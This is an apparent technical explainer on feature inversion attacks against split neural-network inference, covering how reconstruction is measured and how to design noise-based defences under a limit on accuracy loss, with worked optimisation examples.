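# Protecting features sent to a remote model from inversion while limiting the loss of accuracy

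## How split inference exposes the input, and what the data owner can change

Split inference runs one neural network on two machines. A device with little computing power, such as a phone, drone or camera, runs the first layers and sends their output, called features, to a server, which runs the rest and produces the answer. Engineers use it mainly to save time, battery and bandwidth. The features often describe the input well enough for the server, or anyone else who obtains them, to reconstruct it, which researchers call feature inversion. Split inference has a reputation for privacy because the original input never leaves the device, but inversion makes that reputation mostly undeserved. A data owner who wants to keep using the server has to alter the features so that reconstruction gets worse while the answer stays about as good.

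Suppose a camera at a building entrance relies on a server to classify its images. The camera runs the layers of the on-device network $f_c$ on an image $x$ and sends the resulting features $z = f_c(x)$, a long list of numbers, to the server. The server runs the server network $f_s$ on them and returns $f_s(z)$. Some papers call the features intermediate activations or smashed data. In *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026) split the image classifier ResNet-18 after the second of its four stages. A colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels, which is 12,288 numbers, then leaves the device as 8,192 features.

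A defended camera sends altered features $z'$ in place of $z$. The change, called a perturbation, can be added noise, a computed shift, or values set to zero. The server then computes $f_s(z')$, which will be wrong somewhat more often. The owner decides in advance how much accuracy they can accept losing, for instance two points, and this limit is called the utility budget. Without a defence, $z' = z$, which is the easiest case for an attacker, but an attacker can run the same attacks on defended features.

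### Two ways to invert features

Both basic attacks began as tools for interpreting neural networks. He, Zhang and Lee (2019) applied them to split inference in *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*.

One is a search. The attacker looks for an image whose features match the ones received:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x'} \; \|f_c(x') - z\|^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(x')$$

He and colleagues start from a uniformly grey image, run it through $f_c$, and measure how far its features are from $z$. They compute how each pixel should change to reduce that distance, move the pixels slightly that way, and repeat, 500 times for an early layer and 5,000 times for a late one. The image prior $\Omega$ is needed because many different images have nearly the same features, and most of them look like static. He and colleagues use total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring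 pixels and so penalises speckle. Features from a deeper split constrain the image less, so $\lambda$ has to be larger.

Later attackers found much better priors. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) describes how a pretrained autoencoder improves the attack by keeping the search close to natural images. In *DRAG* (2025), Lei, Chen and Chen used the public image generator Stable Diffusion for the same purpose.

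To search for the input, an attacker needs the architecture and weights of $f_c$ to compute gradients through it. An attacker with this access is called a white-box attacker. Many owners deploy a network that they downloaded, so an attacker may be able to download it too.

The other attack trains a decoder. The attacker collects images $x_j$ that resemble the victim's, obtains their features by querying the on-device network, and trains a second network $g$ to map features back to images:

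$$\min_{g} \; \sum_j \|g(f_c(x_j)) - x_j\|^2$$

Once $g$ is trained, one pass through it inverts any new set of features. A black-box attacker can train $g$ on pairs of images and features, without seeing the weights of $f_c$. A trained inverter is also much faster than a search at the time of attack. Dong, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy Vulnerability of Split Computing to Data-Free Model Inversion Attacks*, timed one search method at 210 seconds for a batch of four images, against 0.015 seconds for their own trained inverter. If a camera sends features all day, an attacker with a trained inverter can invert every frame, while one using the search can invert only a few chosen frames.

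### Measuring a reconstruction

Four metrics recur in the image literature. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared difference between corresponding pixels. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses MSE in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it equals $-10\log_{10}(\mathrm{MSE})$, the form that *LightSplit* (2026) uses, so halving the MSE adds about 3 dB. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares luminance, contrast and structure, and reaches 1 for identical images. LPIPS passes both images through a pretrained network and measures the distance between their features, which follows human perception more closely than pixel differences do. A defender wants high MSE and LPIPS, and low PSNR and SSIM. For text, token precision is the share of reconstructed tokens that occur in the original, token recall is the share of original tokens that the attacker recovers, and ROUGE-L scores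 the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts.

Pixel error rewards blur. Suppose two images $a$ and $b$ are equally likely and have exactly the same features, for example because the layers discarded the direction of the stripes on a jacket. An attacker who answers with the average of the two, which has a grey smear where the stripes should be, gets a squared error of $\|a-b\|^2/4$ every time. An attacker who answers with $a$ is exactly right half the time and has an error of $\|a-b\|^2$ the other half, which averages to $\|a-b\|^2/2$. The sharp answer has twice the expected error, which lowers PSNR by 3 dB, even though it shows a plausible striped jacket and the blurred answer does not.

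A decoder that minimises squared error learns roughly the average of the candidate images, as Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, and its output is blurry wherever those images differ. Blau and Michaeli proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) that some trade-off between closeness to the original and realism exists for every distortion measure, including SSIM. A defender who checks only PSNR can therefore mistake a sharp, recognisable reconstruction for a failed attack.

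In *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (2023), several annotators judged whether they could recognise each reconstruction, across five datasets and four attacks. The image-fidelity scores PSNR and SSIM correlated only weakly with their answers and often contradicted each other. This makes it hard to trust fixed cut-offs, such as He and colleagues' rule that an image with an SSIM below 0.3 is unrecognisable. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks, adds that a poor image of a face can still preserve identity, while a high SSIM may reflect only the background. It recommends directly measuring whether the private information is exposed and reporting the result alongside image fidelity. Azizian and Bajić (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Autoencoder for Collaborative Object Detection*, do this for street scenes by running face and licence-plate recognition on the reconstructed images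 and reporting how often it succeeds.

### What the attacker needs, and how depth matters

He and colleagues varied the attacker's knowledge and the split point, using a small network with six convolutional layers and the 32-by-32-pixel photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. The figures are structural similarity (SSIM) scores.

| What the attacker has | Split after layer 1 | After layer 4 | After layer 6 |
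|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of $f_c$ (search) | 0.996 | 0.694 | 0.163 |
| Queries and similar images (decoder) | 0.999 | 0.680 | 0.220 |
| Queries, but only random noise as images (decoder) | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.044 |
| No queries; similar images and the architecture of $f_c$ | 0.915 | 0.172 | 0.010 |
| No queries; similar images only | 0.155 | 0.047 | 0.079 |

In the last two rows, the attacker trains a substitute for $f_c$ so that the substitute followed by the real $f_s$ classifies images correctly, then runs the search on the substitute. This works poorly past the first layer. Cutting off queries is therefore a real obstacle, at least for these early methods, but hiding the weights of $f_c$ does little against an attacker who can still collect pairs. Hoefler and colleagues found that the decoder also outperformed the search on a larger network. On undefended ResNet-18 features, the decoder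 reached an SSIM of 0.559 on small natural images and 0.840 on faces, compared with 0.436 and 0.516 for a search with a total-variation prior, though a stronger prior might narrow the gap. A face-recognition network given the decoder's faces picked the right person out of 211 in 38.4% of cases, compared with 0.47% by chance. The decoder may have trained on other photographs of the same people. When Hoefler and colleagues ruled this out in a related test on sparsified features, the rate fell by about four percentage points.

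In every row of the table the attacker does worse after layer 6 than after layer 1. Part of the reason is a theorem, the data-processing inequality, which Azizian and Bajić apply to split networks. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output alone, so it cannot add information about the input:

$$I(x; z_i) \ge I(x; z_{i+1})$$

Here $I$ is mutual information and $z_i$ is the output of layer $i$. The kind of layer also affects how well the input can be reconstructed. A convolution combines only neighbouring values, so its output keeps the layout of the image, while a fully connected layer combines all its input values and usually has far fewer outputs than inputs. He et al. found that reconstruction quality dropped abruptly at the first fully connected layer and recommended keeping at least one such layer on the device.

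The inequality doesn't give the rate at which information is lost, and in practice the loss is slow until near the end of the network. Dong and colleagues inverted RepVGG-A0, an ImageNet classifier with 22 convolutional blocks, using its weights and 10,000 synthetic images but no real ones. They recovered the input nearly perfectly from the features after block 5. The quality of recovery hardly changed between blocks 8 and 16, and outlines, shapes and colours were still visible after block 15. Quality fell sharply only in the last two layers, and after the final, fully connected layer the attacker could make out little more than the predominant colour. A deeper split therefore protects the input, but mostly at depths where the camera would run almost the whole network and have little reason to use a server.

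### FIA-Flow: a few thousand pairs are enough

*What Your Features Reveal* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) presents FIA-Flow, a black-box attack that requires only query access to the on-device network and at most 4,096 image-feature pairs. An earlier black-box attack with a diffusion model used 40,000 pairs.

FIA-Flow works in the compressed space of a pretrained autoencoder, whose encoder $E$ turns an image into a compact code and whose decoder $D$ turns the code back into an image. Inversion takes three steps:

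1. An alignment network $A$ maps the features to a code, $u = A(z)$. Decoding $u$ directly gives a blurry picture, because $u$ has the right format but does not resemble the codes of real photographs.
2. A second network $v$ corrects the code in a single step, $\hat{u} = u + v(u)$.
3. The decoder produces the image, $\hat{x} = D(\hat{u})$.

Training follows the same order. Ren and colleagues first fit $A$ so that $A(z)$ lies close to $E(x)$ and decodes to roughly the right pixels. They then freeze $A$ and train $v$ to move each $u$ along a straight line towards $E(x)$, also penalizing LPIPS and pixel error. The network $v$ starts from the weights of Stable Diffusion 2.1, and training adjusts only a small set of added weights. So few pairs presumably suffice largely because Stable Diffusion has already learned what photographs look like from an enormous number of other pictures. Anyone can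 download Stable Diffusion, so the attacker's need for it does little to protect the camera's owner.

Ren and colleagues tested the attack on undefended features from 1,000 ImageNet photographs. "Recognised" is the share of reconstructions that a ResNet-50 classifier labels correctly. "Same object" is the share for which a vision-language model, after describing the original and the reconstruction, finds the same main object in both.

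| Network and split point | PSNR (dB) | Recognised | Same object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, stage 1 of 4 | 30.01 | 71.3% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, stage 2 | 29.65 | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| ResNet-50, stage 3 | 26.29 | 69.8% | 63.4% |
| ResNet-50, stage 4 | 20.31 | 36.8% | 18.0% |
| Swin-B, early block | 27.29 | 70.6% | 63.2% |
| AlexNet, last convolutional layer | 20.64 | 28.8% | 16.6% |
| YOLO11n (object detector) | 20.90 | 23.6% | 23.9% |
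| DINOv2-B, last block | 20.13 | 42.8% | 30.4% |

Moving the split deeper within the first three stages of ResNet-50 gives the data owner almost no extra protection. The stage-4 figure is harder to interpret because the classifier that judges the reconstructed images has the same architecture as the network under attack, which may overstate the attack's success, and the vision-language model finds the same object only half as often. But with five correction steps instead of one, the vision-language model's figure rises from 18.0% to 37.3%, while PSNR falls from 20.31 to 19.61 dB.

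Stage 4 also gives the clearest example of blurry images scoring better on pixel error than corrected ones. Alignment without the correction step scores a PSNR of 20.36 dB and an SSIM of 0.603, while the full attack scores slightly worse, at 20.31 dB and 0.584. Yet the classifier recognises 36.8% of the corrected images and only 4.4% of the blurry ones.

With only 128 pairs, the attack still reached 27.7% at this layer, the same as with 1,024 pairs and slightly less than with 256. The result did not rise steadily with the number of pairs, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little. Limiting queries to a few hundred would not have stopped the attack.

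Perera and colleagues retrained FIA-Flow on five networks, including the newer DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, with 68,410 pairs and larger images. CLIP, an image-text model, gave 76% to 79% of its one-step reconstructions the same label as the originals. Their own attack feeds the features into the generator throughout the correction instead of only at the start, and it reached 79% to 81%. On all five networks, its LPIPS was lower (better) than one-step FIA-Flow's, but its PSNR was also lower (worse).

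### Who holds the features

An untrusted server and a stolen database of features are different threats, and a defence against one may give no protection against the other. The server is usually modelled as honest but curious. *Position Matters* (Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi, 2026) describes such a server as one that performs the assigned inference correctly but may also attempt to reconstruct the private input. It receives the features of every frame, holds $f_s$, and often knows $f_c$ too, since in many deployments both halves come from one published network. The server's operator may reconstruct the input without malicious intent. Perera and colleagues propose inversion as a service, so that a person can check the picture behind an alert or run new vision models on it, though the camera's owner may never have agreed to these uses.

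A thief who copies stored features may have neither network and no way to query the camera, but has unlimited time and can wait for better attacks. Encrypting the connection and the disk helps against eavesdroppers and some thieves, but *How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025) points out that encryption does not prevent reconstruction once the features are exposed. The server also has to decrypt the features to use them. Some defences need the server's help. In *DecoyFace* (2026), the device mixes false identity cues into face features and the server suppresses them before recognition. This can mislead an outsider who obtains the protected features, but it looks much weaker against the server, which knows how to remove the decoys.

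Homomorphic encryption would let the server compute on features or images it cannot read, but it can be slow. In *NPUFHE* (2026), running one CIFAR-10 image through ResNet-20, a small network, took 810.70 seconds on a CPU and 9.87 seconds on a specialised accelerator. *PRICE* (2026) cites a system that handles ImageNet-scale networks in a few seconds, but still lists high latency and heavy memory use as drawbacks of running whole networks under encryption.

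### What the owner can change

Which defences remain depends on how much of the system the camera's owner controls. In the most restricted case, the camera came with a fixed network and someone else runs the server, so the owner can only edit the features by inserting a step between $z$ and the transmitter that adds noise or sets values to zero. Dong and colleagues tested defences of this kind. The owner has no direct way of telling which features the server depends on, and so tends to damage useful and private information alike.

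An owner who can also retrain the on-device network can stop some of the private information from entering the features at all. The server network $f_s$ stays as it is, which matters when one server handles many kinds of camera, but it must still be able to use the features it receives. Leggio and colleagues do this for vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and tag each patch with its position. They remove the position tags and retrain the on-device layers by knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. Keeping the new layers secret may not add protection, because an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and trains on defended features, may need only pairs of inputs and their defended features. *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* (2026), which combines noise with a small trainable adapter on the device,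 assumes that the attacker never obtains the adapter.

An owner may be able to query the server network whether or not they have the right to retrain $f_c$. They can then send candidate features $z'$ and use the answers to measure directly whether a perturbation stays within the utility budget. Queries do not return gradients, but the owner can estimate them from many small variations if the server reports probabilities and not just a label. Test images should be ones the owner would not mind the server seeing.

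With the weights of $f_s$, the owner can compute exactly how each feature affects the answer and put the perturbation where it reduces accuracy least. If the server's operator cooperates, the owner can also retrain both halves together, so that $f_s$ learns to work with the altered features. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025) train their defence this way in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*. Joint retraining requires the operator's cooperation even when the network is published and anyone can download it and compute gradients through it, because only the operator decides which version the server runs.

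## Writing the defence as an optimisation problem with a utility limit

However much of the system the owner controls, the decision is the same: what to send in place of $z$. A defence is a rule for deciding this, possibly using random numbers. Mathematically it is a conditional distribution $q(z' \mid z)$, which gives the probability of sending each $z'$ when the true features are $z$. Among the rules that keep the server's answers good enough, the owner wants the one under which even the best attacker reconstructs badly:

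$$\max_{q}\;\min_{A}\;\mathbb{E}\,\|A(z')-x\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f_s(z'),y)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\,\ell(f_s(z),y)+\varepsilon$$

The attack $A$ is any function that turns the received features into a guess at the input. The correct answer is $y$, the task loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the server's answer is, and $\varepsilon$ is the utility budget. The expectations average over inputs and over the defence's random numbers. If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $\varepsilon = 0.02$ is a budget of two percentage points of accuracy.

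Problems of this kind were studied before split inference. In *Privacy Against Statistical Inference*, du Pin Calmon and Fawaz (2012) considered a user who sends distorted measurements to an honest but curious analyst. They assumed that the analyst knows the statistics of the data and the distorting rule. The same assumption is implicit in the formula above, because the minimum over $A$ comes after the choice of $q$.

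### The owner moves first

Suppose the input is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the features equal the input, and the defence flips their sign. A decoder trained on undefended features gets every answer wrong, with a squared error of 4. An attacker who ignores the features and always answers 0 has an error of 1. An attacker who knows about the flip, or retrains on flipped features, has an error of 0. The inner minimum is therefore 0, so the defence is worthless. The first decoder does worse than blind guessing only because it misreads the flipped features.

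For squared error, theory gives the best attacker exactly. It answers with the average of all inputs that could have produced $z'$, weighted by their probability, and its error is the variance that remains:

$$\min_A \mathbb{E}\,\|A(z')-x\|^2=\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\mathbb{E}[x\mid z']\|^2$$

Xia and colleagues start their analysis from this fact, but it doesn't solve the problem in practice, because nobody has the full distribution of photographs that fit a given set of features. Squared error also rewards blur, as the striped jacket showed. The best attacker changes with the choice of loss. *Context-Aware Generative Adversarial Privacy* (Huang, Kairouz and colleagues, 2017) works out the case where the attacker scores only for an exactly correct guess. The best attacker then names the most probable value instead of the average.

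Since the exact inner minimum cannot be computed in practice, practical methods replace it with something easier to compute. Huang and colleagues train one neural network as the attacker and another as the defence. They alternate several passes over the data for the attacker with one pass for the defence, so that the defence always trains against an attacker that has nearly adapted to it. They tested this on two small statistical models for which they could also derive the optimal defence, and the trained defence matched it. Those models had only one or two variables, so the result is weak evidence that a trained attacker comes close to the best possible one for photographs.

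Other methods don't retrain an attacker. *Privacy-preserving Adversarial Facial Features* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) maximises the error of one fixed shadow model, a decoder that the defender trains to stand in for the attacker's. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) uses a local approximation of how a change in the features alters the reconstructed input. Xia and colleagues estimate how uncertain the input remains once the features are known.

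Simplifying the attacker is riskier than simplifying the defence. Many methods restrict the defence, for example to adding Gaussian noise. The owner may then miss a better defence, but the best attacker's error, if they could compute it, would still correctly measure the protection from the noise they chose. If a method instead replaces the best attacker with a particular decoder, that decoder's error overestimates the protection by an unknown amount, because the decoder does at least as badly as the best attacker. Optimising the defence against that decoder tends to widen the gap, since the optimisation favours changes that this decoder handles badly.

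### Forms of the utility limit

The constraint gets the same treatment. Four forms are common, and they promise quite different things.

| Limit | What it guarantees | What the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy falls by at most $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy over the whole mix of inputs | Labelled test inputs and answers from $f_s$ |
| Same predicted label for every input | Every answer, and so accuracy, stays as it was | The label for the undefended features, found without sending them |
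| $\|z'-z\|\le\mu$ | Only the size of the change | Nothing beyond $z$ |
| A penalty weight $\beta$ on task loss | No particular level of accuracy | Usually gradients through $f_s$ |

**Average accuracy** is closest to what most owners mean by a budget, and they can check it with queries alone. However, the errors a defence causes may be concentrated in one group. If 2% of the camera's images show people in wheelchairs, a defence could make the server get all of them wrong and still meet a two-point limit. *Information-Theoretic Privacy with General Distortion Constraints* (2017) compares the smallest leakage possible under a limit on average damage and under a stricter limit on how often each amount of damage may occur.

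Accuracy is also awkward to optimise. It changes in jumps as answers switch from right to wrong, so it has no useful gradient, and methods usually train on a smooth loss such as cross-entropy. But cross-entropy can rise without any drop in accuracy, as when a defence lowers the server's confidence without changing its answers. The owner should therefore set the final strength of the defence by measuring accuracy on images that the training didn't use, with enough of them to estimate the drop precisely. If the true drop is two percentage points, all from right answers that turn wrong, a test on 1,000 images will usually give an estimate between 1.1 and 2.9 points.

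**An unchanged label** for every input is a much stronger guarantee. *ADS-C* (2026) achieves it in a related problem, stopping people from training a copy of a classifier on its outputs. For each input, the method computes the largest change to the classifier's output probabilities that provably keeps the same top class. The classifier's accuracy stays exactly the same, while a copy trained on the altered probabilities loses 17.4 points of accuracy on the CIFAR-100 image dataset.

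In that method, the classifier's output is available before anything is changed, but a camera must choose $z'$ before the server runs. Asking the server for the label of $z$ would mean sending $z$, which the defence is meant to avoid. The owner therefore needs a copy of $f_s$ on a trusted machine, or a proven bound on how quickly the server's scores can change. If the gap between the top two scores changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a change to $z$ shorter than the gap divided by $L$ can't alter the label. For deep networks, the provable values of $L$ are usually too large to allow much change.

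A norm bound is appealing because it needs no access to the server. Wang and colleagues bound the size of their noise to preserve recognition accuracy. Fan and Wang do the same for language models because they treat the server as a black box, and they argue that smaller changes affect its output less. Smaller changes do tend to have less effect, but a bound on their size doesn't limit the loss of accuracy. *Meta Invariance Defense Towards Generalizable Robustness to Unknown Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes the standard attack on a classifier as maximising the classification loss subject to a bound on the norm of the change. The defence uses the same constraint, so it permits every change that such an attacker could make, and researchers have known for years that tiny changes of this kind can make a network give the wrong answer.

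The direction of change in the features that most disturbs the reconstruction may be one that the server relies on, particularly in face recognition, where appearance matters to both. An owner can still use a norm bound by trying several values of $\mu$, measuring accuracy at each, and choosing the largest that keeps the loss of accuracy within the limit. The guarantee on accuracy then comes from the measurement. A norm bound also limits the protection, since an attacker who receives $z'$ knows $z$ to within $\mu$. The defence works only to the extent that small errors in the features turn into large errors in the reconstructed input.

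**A penalty weight** removes the limit and puts the task loss into the objective. The owner maximises

$$\text{reconstruction error} - \beta\cdot\text{task loss}$$

for some fixed $\beta$. The accuracy that comes out depends on $\beta$ in a way that the owner can't read off in advance. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is a poor default for any requirement that is meant to be firm. In one of their examples, a network had to have at least half of its weights set to zero. Finding a suitable penalty took seven complete training runs: two to bracket the target and five to close in on it.

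Sometimes no weight reproduces the solution to the constrained problem. The same paper gives the example of minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the solution is $x=\pi/6$. Suppose we replace the limit with a penalty and minimise $\cos x + c\sin x$ instead. For every $c$ below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is twice the limit. For every $c$ above 1, it is at 0, where $\sin x$ is smaller than it needs to be. At $c=1$, both endpoints are minima. As $\beta$ changes, a defence could likewise jump from losing too much accuracy to giving too little protection.

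The fix that Ramirez and colleagues illustrate is to let the weight move during training. It rises while the task loss is above the limit and falls while there is room to spare:

$$\beta \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\;\beta+\eta\,(\text{task loss}-\text{limit})\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. On their cosine example, this needed an extra damping term before it settled on the right answer, and a limit that holds on training data may still fail on new data. Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues (2019), in *Shredder*, take a simpler route. They state the limit as a constraint, train with a penalty weight that they lower on a preset schedule, and then keep only the noise that meets the accuracy target on held-out data.

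Holding a trained defence to an exact limit can be fiddly even in toy problems. In *Minimax Data Sanitization with Distortion Constraint and Adversarial Inference*, Moatazedian, Yakimenka and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to disguise a single Gaussian variable from two adversaries while letting an authorised receiver recover it to within a set error limit. They penalised any departure from the limit with a weight of 1,000, kept only training epochs that ended in a narrow band just below it, and accepted a run only if both adversaries did worse than at the previous, tighter limit. The results closely match the theoretical optimum, but the acceptance rule guarantees that the adversaries do worse as the limit loosens.

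### Minimising information instead of maximising error

An attacker might answer with a probability for every possible input instead of one picture. A natural penalty is $-\log p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability that the attacker gave to the true input. Before seeing the features, the best possible average penalty is the entropy $H(x)$. Afterwards it is the conditional entropy $H(x \mid z')$. The difference is the mutual information $I(x;z')$, so the defence problem becomes

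$$\min_{q}\; I(x;z') \quad\text{subject to the same utility limit}$$

du Pin Calmon and Fawaz derive the information form in this way, and *Robust Machine Learning via Privacy/Rate-Distortion Theory* (2020) states the equivalence with a max-min problem as a lemma. The attacker hasn't gone away, but the minimum over attackers now has a name and a formula.

In split inference, the features $z=f_c(x)$ are a fixed function of the input, and $z'$ depends on the input only through $z$. Therefore $I(x;z')=I(z;z')$, and the owner can work with the features alone. When the data take finitely many values, du Pin Calmon and Fawaz show that the problem is convex, so standard solvers find the true optimum. But the problem is too large to solve this way for the split ResNet-18 in the previous section, which sends 8,192 features. Even if each feature could only be on or off, $q$ would need an entry for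 every pair among $2^{8192}$ vectors. Practical methods instead estimate the information or use a stand-in for it. For example, Mireshghallah and colleagues train on the size of the noise relative to the features.

Keeping the mutual information $I(x;z')$ small limits what any attacker with a bounded loss function can gain from seeing $z'$, whatever that loss measures. *Lossy Compression of Noisy Data for Private and Data-Efficient Learning* (Isik and Weissman, 2022) cites a result that this gain is at most a constant times $\sqrt{I(x;z')}$. However, mutual information counts every bit equally, so a bit about the wallpaper in a photo counts as much as a bit about the identity of the person in front of it.

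Both objectives are averages, so a defence could score reasonably well on them while exposing half the visitors completely, for example by randomly sending either pure noise or the undefended features for each frame. For this reason, du Pin Calmon and Fawaz offer a second measure, the maximum information leakage, which is the leakage from the single most revealing output. An owner who cares about each visitor and not just the typical one should probably prefer a measure like this, though it is harder to estimate.

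### An example with two coordinates

The following example can be solved by hand. Let $x=(x_1,x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Let $z=x$, and let the correct answer and the server's answer both be the sign of $z_1$, so the server never uses $z_2$.

Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the first coordinate. The noisy value has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$ with the original, and two normal variables with correlation $\rho$ have different signs with probability $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. The noise therefore flips the answer with probability

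$$\frac{\arctan(\sigma)}{\pi}$$

A two-point budget requires $\arctan(\sigma)\le 0.02\pi$, which allows $\sigma$ of about 0.063.

The best attacker shrinks the noisy value slightly towards zero, and its squared error on that coordinate is $\sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)$, about 0.004. If the owner adds the same noise to both coordinates, the total error is about 0.008. An attacker who never saw the features would have an error of 2, so this is almost no protection. But noise on the second coordinate does not reduce accuracy, however large it is. With unlimited noise there, the attacker can only guess that coordinate's mean, and the total error rises to about 1.004 for the same two-point loss of accuracy.

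Nearly all of the gain comes from knowing what the server does not use. Additive noise still leaves the coordinate needed for the task exposed, since the attacker knows $x_1$ to within about 0.063. Equal noise reveals about 8.0 bits, while the better allocation reveals about 4.0 bits, all of them about $x_1$.

The example also shows why a norm bound is a poor substitute for a limit on accuracy loss. A shift of length 0.063 that always pushes $x_1$ towards the opposite sign changes the answer whenever $|x_1|<0.063$, which is about 5% of inputs. A shift of any length along the second coordinate changes no answers. A norm bound allows the same length of shift in both directions, so it is too loose for the first coordinate and needlessly restricts shifts along the second.

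The owner can do better than additive noise here if the device sends only the sign of $x_1$, as +1 or −1, and replaces $x_2$ with 0. The server's answer is then always right. The attacker learns only the sign of $x_1$, so the best guess for $x_1$ is $\pm\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about $\pm 0.80$. The remaining error is $1-2/\pi$, about 0.363, on the first coordinate and 1 on the second.

| Defence | Accuracy loss | Attacker's squared error | Information revealed |
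|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise on both coordinates | 2 points | 0.008 | 8.0 bits |
| Same noise on $x_1$, unlimited noise on $x_2$ | 2 points | 1.004 | 4.0 bits |
| Send only the sign of $x_1$ | 0 | 1.363 | 1 bit |

No defence that preserves every answer can do better than the last row, because the attacker can always read the sign from the server's answer. Real networks don't indicate which single bit the task needs, so an owner can rarely achieve this result. The comparison still shows how much an owner can give up by choosing additive noise, even before any tuning.

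### Dividing noise among many features

The server uses most features a little, so they fall between the two extremes. The calculation extends to this case if the features are independent Gaussian variables with variances $\lambda_i$ and the defence adds independent Gaussian noise with variances $s_i$. The best attacker's squared error on feature $i$ is then $\lambda_i s_i/(\lambda_i+s_i)$. This is roughly $s_i$ when the noise is small, and levels off at $\lambda_i$, the error of guessing the mean, when the noise is very large.

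Let $h_i$ be the task's sensitivity to feature $i$, the rise in task loss per unit of noise variance. For a smooth loss and small noise, the first-order effects of the noise cancel on average, and the rise is proportional to the variance, so the total cost is about $\sum_i h_i s_i$. The owner solves

$$\max_{s_i\ge 0}\;\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i s_i}{\lambda_i+s_i}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i h_i s_i\le B$$

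where $B$ is the budget in units of task loss. Each term has diminishing returns, so the best allocation is the one where the last unit of budget buys the same extra error on every feature that gets noise. Call that common rate $m$. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\lambda_i^2}{(\lambda_i+s_i)^2}=m\,h_i$$

Taking the square root and solving for $s_i$, and setting the noise to zero wherever the result would be negative, gives

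$$s_i=\lambda_i\cdot\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{m\,h_i}}-1\right)$$

The owner then adjusts $m$ until the total cost equals $B$. A feature with $h_i=0$ gets unlimited noise, as $x_2$ did.

Whether a feature gets any noise depends only on its sensitivity, because adding a small amount of noise variance to a noiseless feature increases the reconstruction error equally for every feature. For a given sensitivity, the noise variance added is proportional to the feature's variance. Substituting this noise variance into the error formula gives an attacker's error of $\lambda_i(1-\sqrt{m h_i})$ on a noisy feature, so the error is the same fraction of the variance for any two noisy features with the same sensitivity.

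For instance, take two features of variance 1 with sensitivities 1 and 0.01, and a budget of 0.04. The formula gives $m=4$, with no noise on the first feature and noise of variance 4 on the second. The attacker's total error is 0.8, compared with 0.076 if the same budget were spent on equal noise for both features. The first feature gets no noise until the budget exceeds 0.09, when the attacker's error on the second is already 0.9.

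The information form divides the budget differently, putting at least a little noise on every feature, because a Gaussian feature with no noise would reveal unlimited information. A defender can therefore leave sensitive features untouched when the concern is pixel error, but not when the aim is to bound every kind of attacker.

Published methods use closely related formulas. *CANAL* (2026), which adds noise to the features of medical scans, fixes the level of privacy and minimises the harm to the task. Its closed-form solution also gives less noise to more important channels, with importance measured by the squared gradients of the task loss. *Gaussian Mechanisms Against Statistical Inference* (2021) drops the assumption of independence and solves a convex program to find the full covariance of the noise and a linear transformation of the data. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) proves that,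 under conditions that include unequal returns to noise in at least two directions, the best noise is never equal in all directions.

The formula is best used as a guide to where to add noise. Real features are neither Gaussian nor independent, and an error in the features isn't the same as an error in the pixels. The formula also treats accuracy loss as linear in the noise variance, which is inaccurate near a sharp decision boundary. In the two-coordinate example, the loss grows with the standard deviation of the noise rather than its variance, so a little noise reduces accuracy more than the formula predicts. An owner would still have to measure accuracy and scale all the noise up or down together.

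### A one-to-one change removes no information

The sign flip earlier failed for a reason that applies to a large class of defences. Let $z'=T(z)$, where $T$ uses no random numbers and never maps two different feature vectors to the same $z'$. Then $T$ has an inverse. Take any attack $A$ on undefended features, and define an attack on the defended ones by

$$A'(z')=A\bigl(T^{-1}(z')\bigr)$$

Since $T^{-1}(z')=z$, this produces the same picture as $A$ for every input. Conversely, an attacker who holds $z$ can compute $T(z)$ and run any attack designed for defended features. The best achievable error is therefore the same with or without the defence. The argument does not depend on squared error, so it also holds for SSIM, LPIPS or human judgement of the picture. Applying the data-processing inequality in both directions shows that the mutual information is also unchanged, $I(x;z')=I(x;z)$.

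Such a change can still reduce accuracy, because $f_s$ is designed for $z$ but receives a different input. The owner may therefore lose as much accuracy as the utility limit allows and get no protection against an attacker who knows $T$.

The attacker doesn't need a formula for $T^{-1}$ either, because it can learn $A'$ directly by training a decoder on pairs of inputs and defended features. This may take more data or a larger decoder, so a complicated $T$ can make an attack harder. A $T$ that resisted all feasible computation would amount to encryption, which with a fixed key can be one-to-one and still stop anyone without the key. But the server needs features that $f_s$ can work on, and an attacking server can also use whatever makes that possible.

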